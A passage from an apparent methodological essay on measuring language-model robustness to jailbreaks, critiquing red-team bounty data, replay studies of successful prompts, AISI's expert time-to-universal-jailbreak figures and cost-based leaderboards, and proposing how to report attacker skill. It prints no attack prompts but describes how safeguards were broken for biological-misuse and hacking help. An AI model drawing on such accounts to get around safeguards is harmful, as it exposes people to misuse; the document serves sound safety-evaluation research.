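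The bounty also discouraged people from sharing successful attacks, which Guo and colleagues say would lead to overestimates of individual ability. Yet their results combine everyone. A joint model could estimate the spread of skill, the three robustness values and the 19 task difficulties together. It would need random effects for the attackers, because the 804 tasks amount to only about six per person. (Ten each would have made 1,270. If people skipped tasks that looked hopeless, the published rates are too high.)

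The three systems shared one attacker pool, so they can be compared without equating as long as the best attackers weren't concentrated on one system. Comparing GPT-5-Mini-R with a release tested by new people next year would require equating. To link the two pools, the new attackers could also attack GPT-5-Mini with the same tasks, bounty and graders.

### Replaying successful prompts

Another OpenAI study had people write new attacks and then reused the successful ones. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether o1-preview resists attacks better when it spends more computing power on reasoning before it answers. Forty red-teamers attacked it at five levels of computing power, in a random order and without knowing the level. They continued until they had 20 successful prompts for each level. The researchers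 then replayed each prompt at the four levels where it hadn't originated, so each level received 80 prompts:

| Level of computing power | Success rate of replayed prompts | Average attempts per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

The highest level appears more robust than the lowest on both measures, by roughly 0.8 in log-odds on attempts and 0.9 on replays. With only 20 successes per level, the differences between the middle levels could easily be due to chance.

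The replays have a selection problem because the levels didn't receive the same prompts. Level 1 received prompts that had beaten levels 2 to 5, and level 5 received prompts that had beaten levels 1 to 4. A prompt that beats a robust target is likely to be stronger than one that beats a weak target. Level 1 therefore got a somewhat harder test, which makes it look weaker than it is.

For example, suppose two targets have robustness 0 and 1, and red-teamers write equal numbers of prompts with strengths of 1 and −1. Strong prompts make up 73% of those that beat the weaker target and 81% of those that beat the more robust one. If each target is then tested on the prompts that beat the other, the success rate is 64% against the weaker target and 40% against the more robust one. If both had received the prompts that beat the weaker target, the rates would have been 61% and 40%. The bias is small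 here, but it would be larger if the prompts or the targets differed more.

An analyst can correct for this simply by comparing levels 1 and 5 on the 60 prompts from levels 2, 3 and 4, which the study sent to both. The same method works for any other pair of levels. A statistical model with a separate strength for each prompt could use all 400 replays at once.

Replay success rates also lack a natural baseline. A prompt that succeeded once may have done so by chance and might fail if sent to the same level again, as many successful attacks did in the Gray Swan contest. If only half of the prompts would work again at their original level, a 36% success rate elsewhere would mean that most of the reliable ones carried over. Replaying the prompts at their original level too would provide the baseline.

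### How evaluators compare releases now

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on many harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. The experts needed 10 minutes to get the first to help with biological misuse and over 7 hours for the second. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies gives a range of about 30 minutes to 5 hours for recent models from different providers. AISI's team later needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

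Expert time is easy to understand, and it still distinguishes between systems when experts eventually break all of them. But it also depends on the experts' skill, so if AISI's team improved during those six months, the fortyfold increase understates the improvement in safeguards. The first attack also used a publicly known weakness, while the second required a new jailbreak, so part of the difference may reflect which weaknesses were public at the time.

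A single time per system is also a very noisy measurement. If an expert had the same chance of success each minute, one attack on each system would give a 95% interval for the true ratio from about 1 to over 1,000. The figure of 40 is imprecise, although AISI's wider testing makes a real improvement much more likely than this calculation alone suggests.

The research group FAR.AI measures robustness in money instead of time. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports attempts to reliably jailbreak four models. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks. The comparison is fair because all four models were tested under identical conditions. Adding a fifth model next year would require the same attack methods at the same prices, or an anchor.

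The *jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper* from MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, defines a model's Resilience Gap as its share of safe responses without an attack minus its share under attack. Using the same judge for both shares is sensible, but differences in percentage points can mislead. A drop from 98% to 88% and a drop from 70% to 60% are both 10 points, but in log-odds the first is 1.9 and the second is 0.4.

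The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a severity rating for individual jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the rating considers how much capability a jailbreak provides, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. The rating applies to the attack, not the person who found it. Gray Swan has ranked the people in its arena by prize winnings, with the top participant at $10,870. Winnings depend on skill, but also on how many contests a person enters and how much each one pays.

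None of these measures estimates attackers' skill and models' robustness together. RedTeam Arena's ratings did, but only for a game about forbidden words. AISI found that a model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variance in its robustness to attacks from a public contest. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a more capable release is more robust, and have to test each one.

### What to report

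A robustness of 1.25 means nothing to a reader who doesn't know where the scale starts. It is clearer to publish the predicted success rate of a specific attacker with a specific number of attempts. In the example with releases A and B, the reference attacker could be someone who breaks C half of the time. With 200 attempts in each pairing, the report might look like this:

| Reference attacker, one attempt | Release A | Release B |
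|---|---|---|
| Breaks C 50% of the time | 30% (22% to 39%) | 22% (16% to 30%) |
| Breaks C 70% of the time | 50% (40% to 60%) | 40% (31% to 50%) |

The brackets contain 95% intervals, calculated by assuming that attackers within each pool are equally skilled and that C hasn't changed, so drift would add to the uncertainty. The report should also give the interval for the difference between the releases. Here it runs from −0.2 to 1.0 in log-odds, which includes zero, so the releases could be equally robust.

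Predicting success over more attempts requires an estimate of how much the goals vary in difficulty. If every attempt were independent with the same chance of success, ten attempts by the first reference attacker would break A 97% of the time and B 92% of the time. Real rates would probably be lower, because some goals are much harder than others. The attempt limit should match the use. For example, a service that bans people after three suspicious requests needs a prediction for three attempts.

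An AI model makes a convenient reference attacker because other people can run it. Shbita, Hind and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON*, describe one of their tests in this way: DeepSeek-V3.2 attacks, a 120-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS judges, and each attack has a budget of 20 turns. Someone could repeat the test on a later model, provided that they also had the same instructions and settings. (In that paper, "robustness" means 1 minus the attack success rate, so it is a percentage, not a value on the log-odds scale.)

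Evaluators should publish each attacker's attempts and successes against each target under a pseudonym, along with the dates. Without these records, nobody can later connect the results to a new attacker pool or check for mixed skills.

### Does only the strongest attacker matter?

One objection is that average attackers are irrelevant to security. A determined criminal needs only one success, and once somebody publishes a working jailbreak, a novice can copy it. By this argument, evaluators should hire the best attackers they can find and report whether they succeeded.

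This standard makes sense for attacks with catastrophic consequences, but it can't rank current systems very well. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, so all of them fail. The time and skill an attack requires still matter, because they affect how many people can carry it out. AISI expects a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop an attack like the one that took 7 hours, and argues that strong safeguards can delay misuse even if they can't prevent all of it.

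The best attacker's result also depends on the size of the pool. If skills follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 10 attackers is on average 1.5 units above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. If evaluators judged each release by its best attacker, a release tested by 1,000 people would look on average 1.7 units weaker than an identical one tested by 10. Picking the highest observed success rate also favours people who got lucky.

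A fixed percentile avoids the first problem. Evaluators could report predicted success for the median attacker and for one at the 95th percentile of a named pool. Zaremba and colleagues made a similar compromise when they tried 35 known jailbreaks on each harmful request and averaged the safety scores of the worst 10% of responses. Their result describes an attacker who knows which methods work best, but it doesn't depend on a single response.

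Predictions for attackers stronger than anyone in the pool are much riskier. Suppose a pool of equally skilled attackers breaks a target 1% of the time. The plain formula, which uses a slope of 1, predicts that an attacker three units more skilled would succeed 17% of the time. If the target's slope is 2, the prediction rises to 80%, and if it is 0.5, the prediction falls to 4%. All three slopes fit the pool's results equally well. This range isn't far-fetched, since the slopes in Panfilov's study differed by a factor of 2.5.

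Even a well-estimated slope applies only to the kinds of attack that people have tried. A stronger attacker may find an attack that works every time, as a new universal jailbreak nearly does. Evaluators can observe a wider range of skill by giving experts more time, details of the safeguards or an attacker model trained against the target. They should then state the highest skill they observed and make no numerical prediction beyond it.
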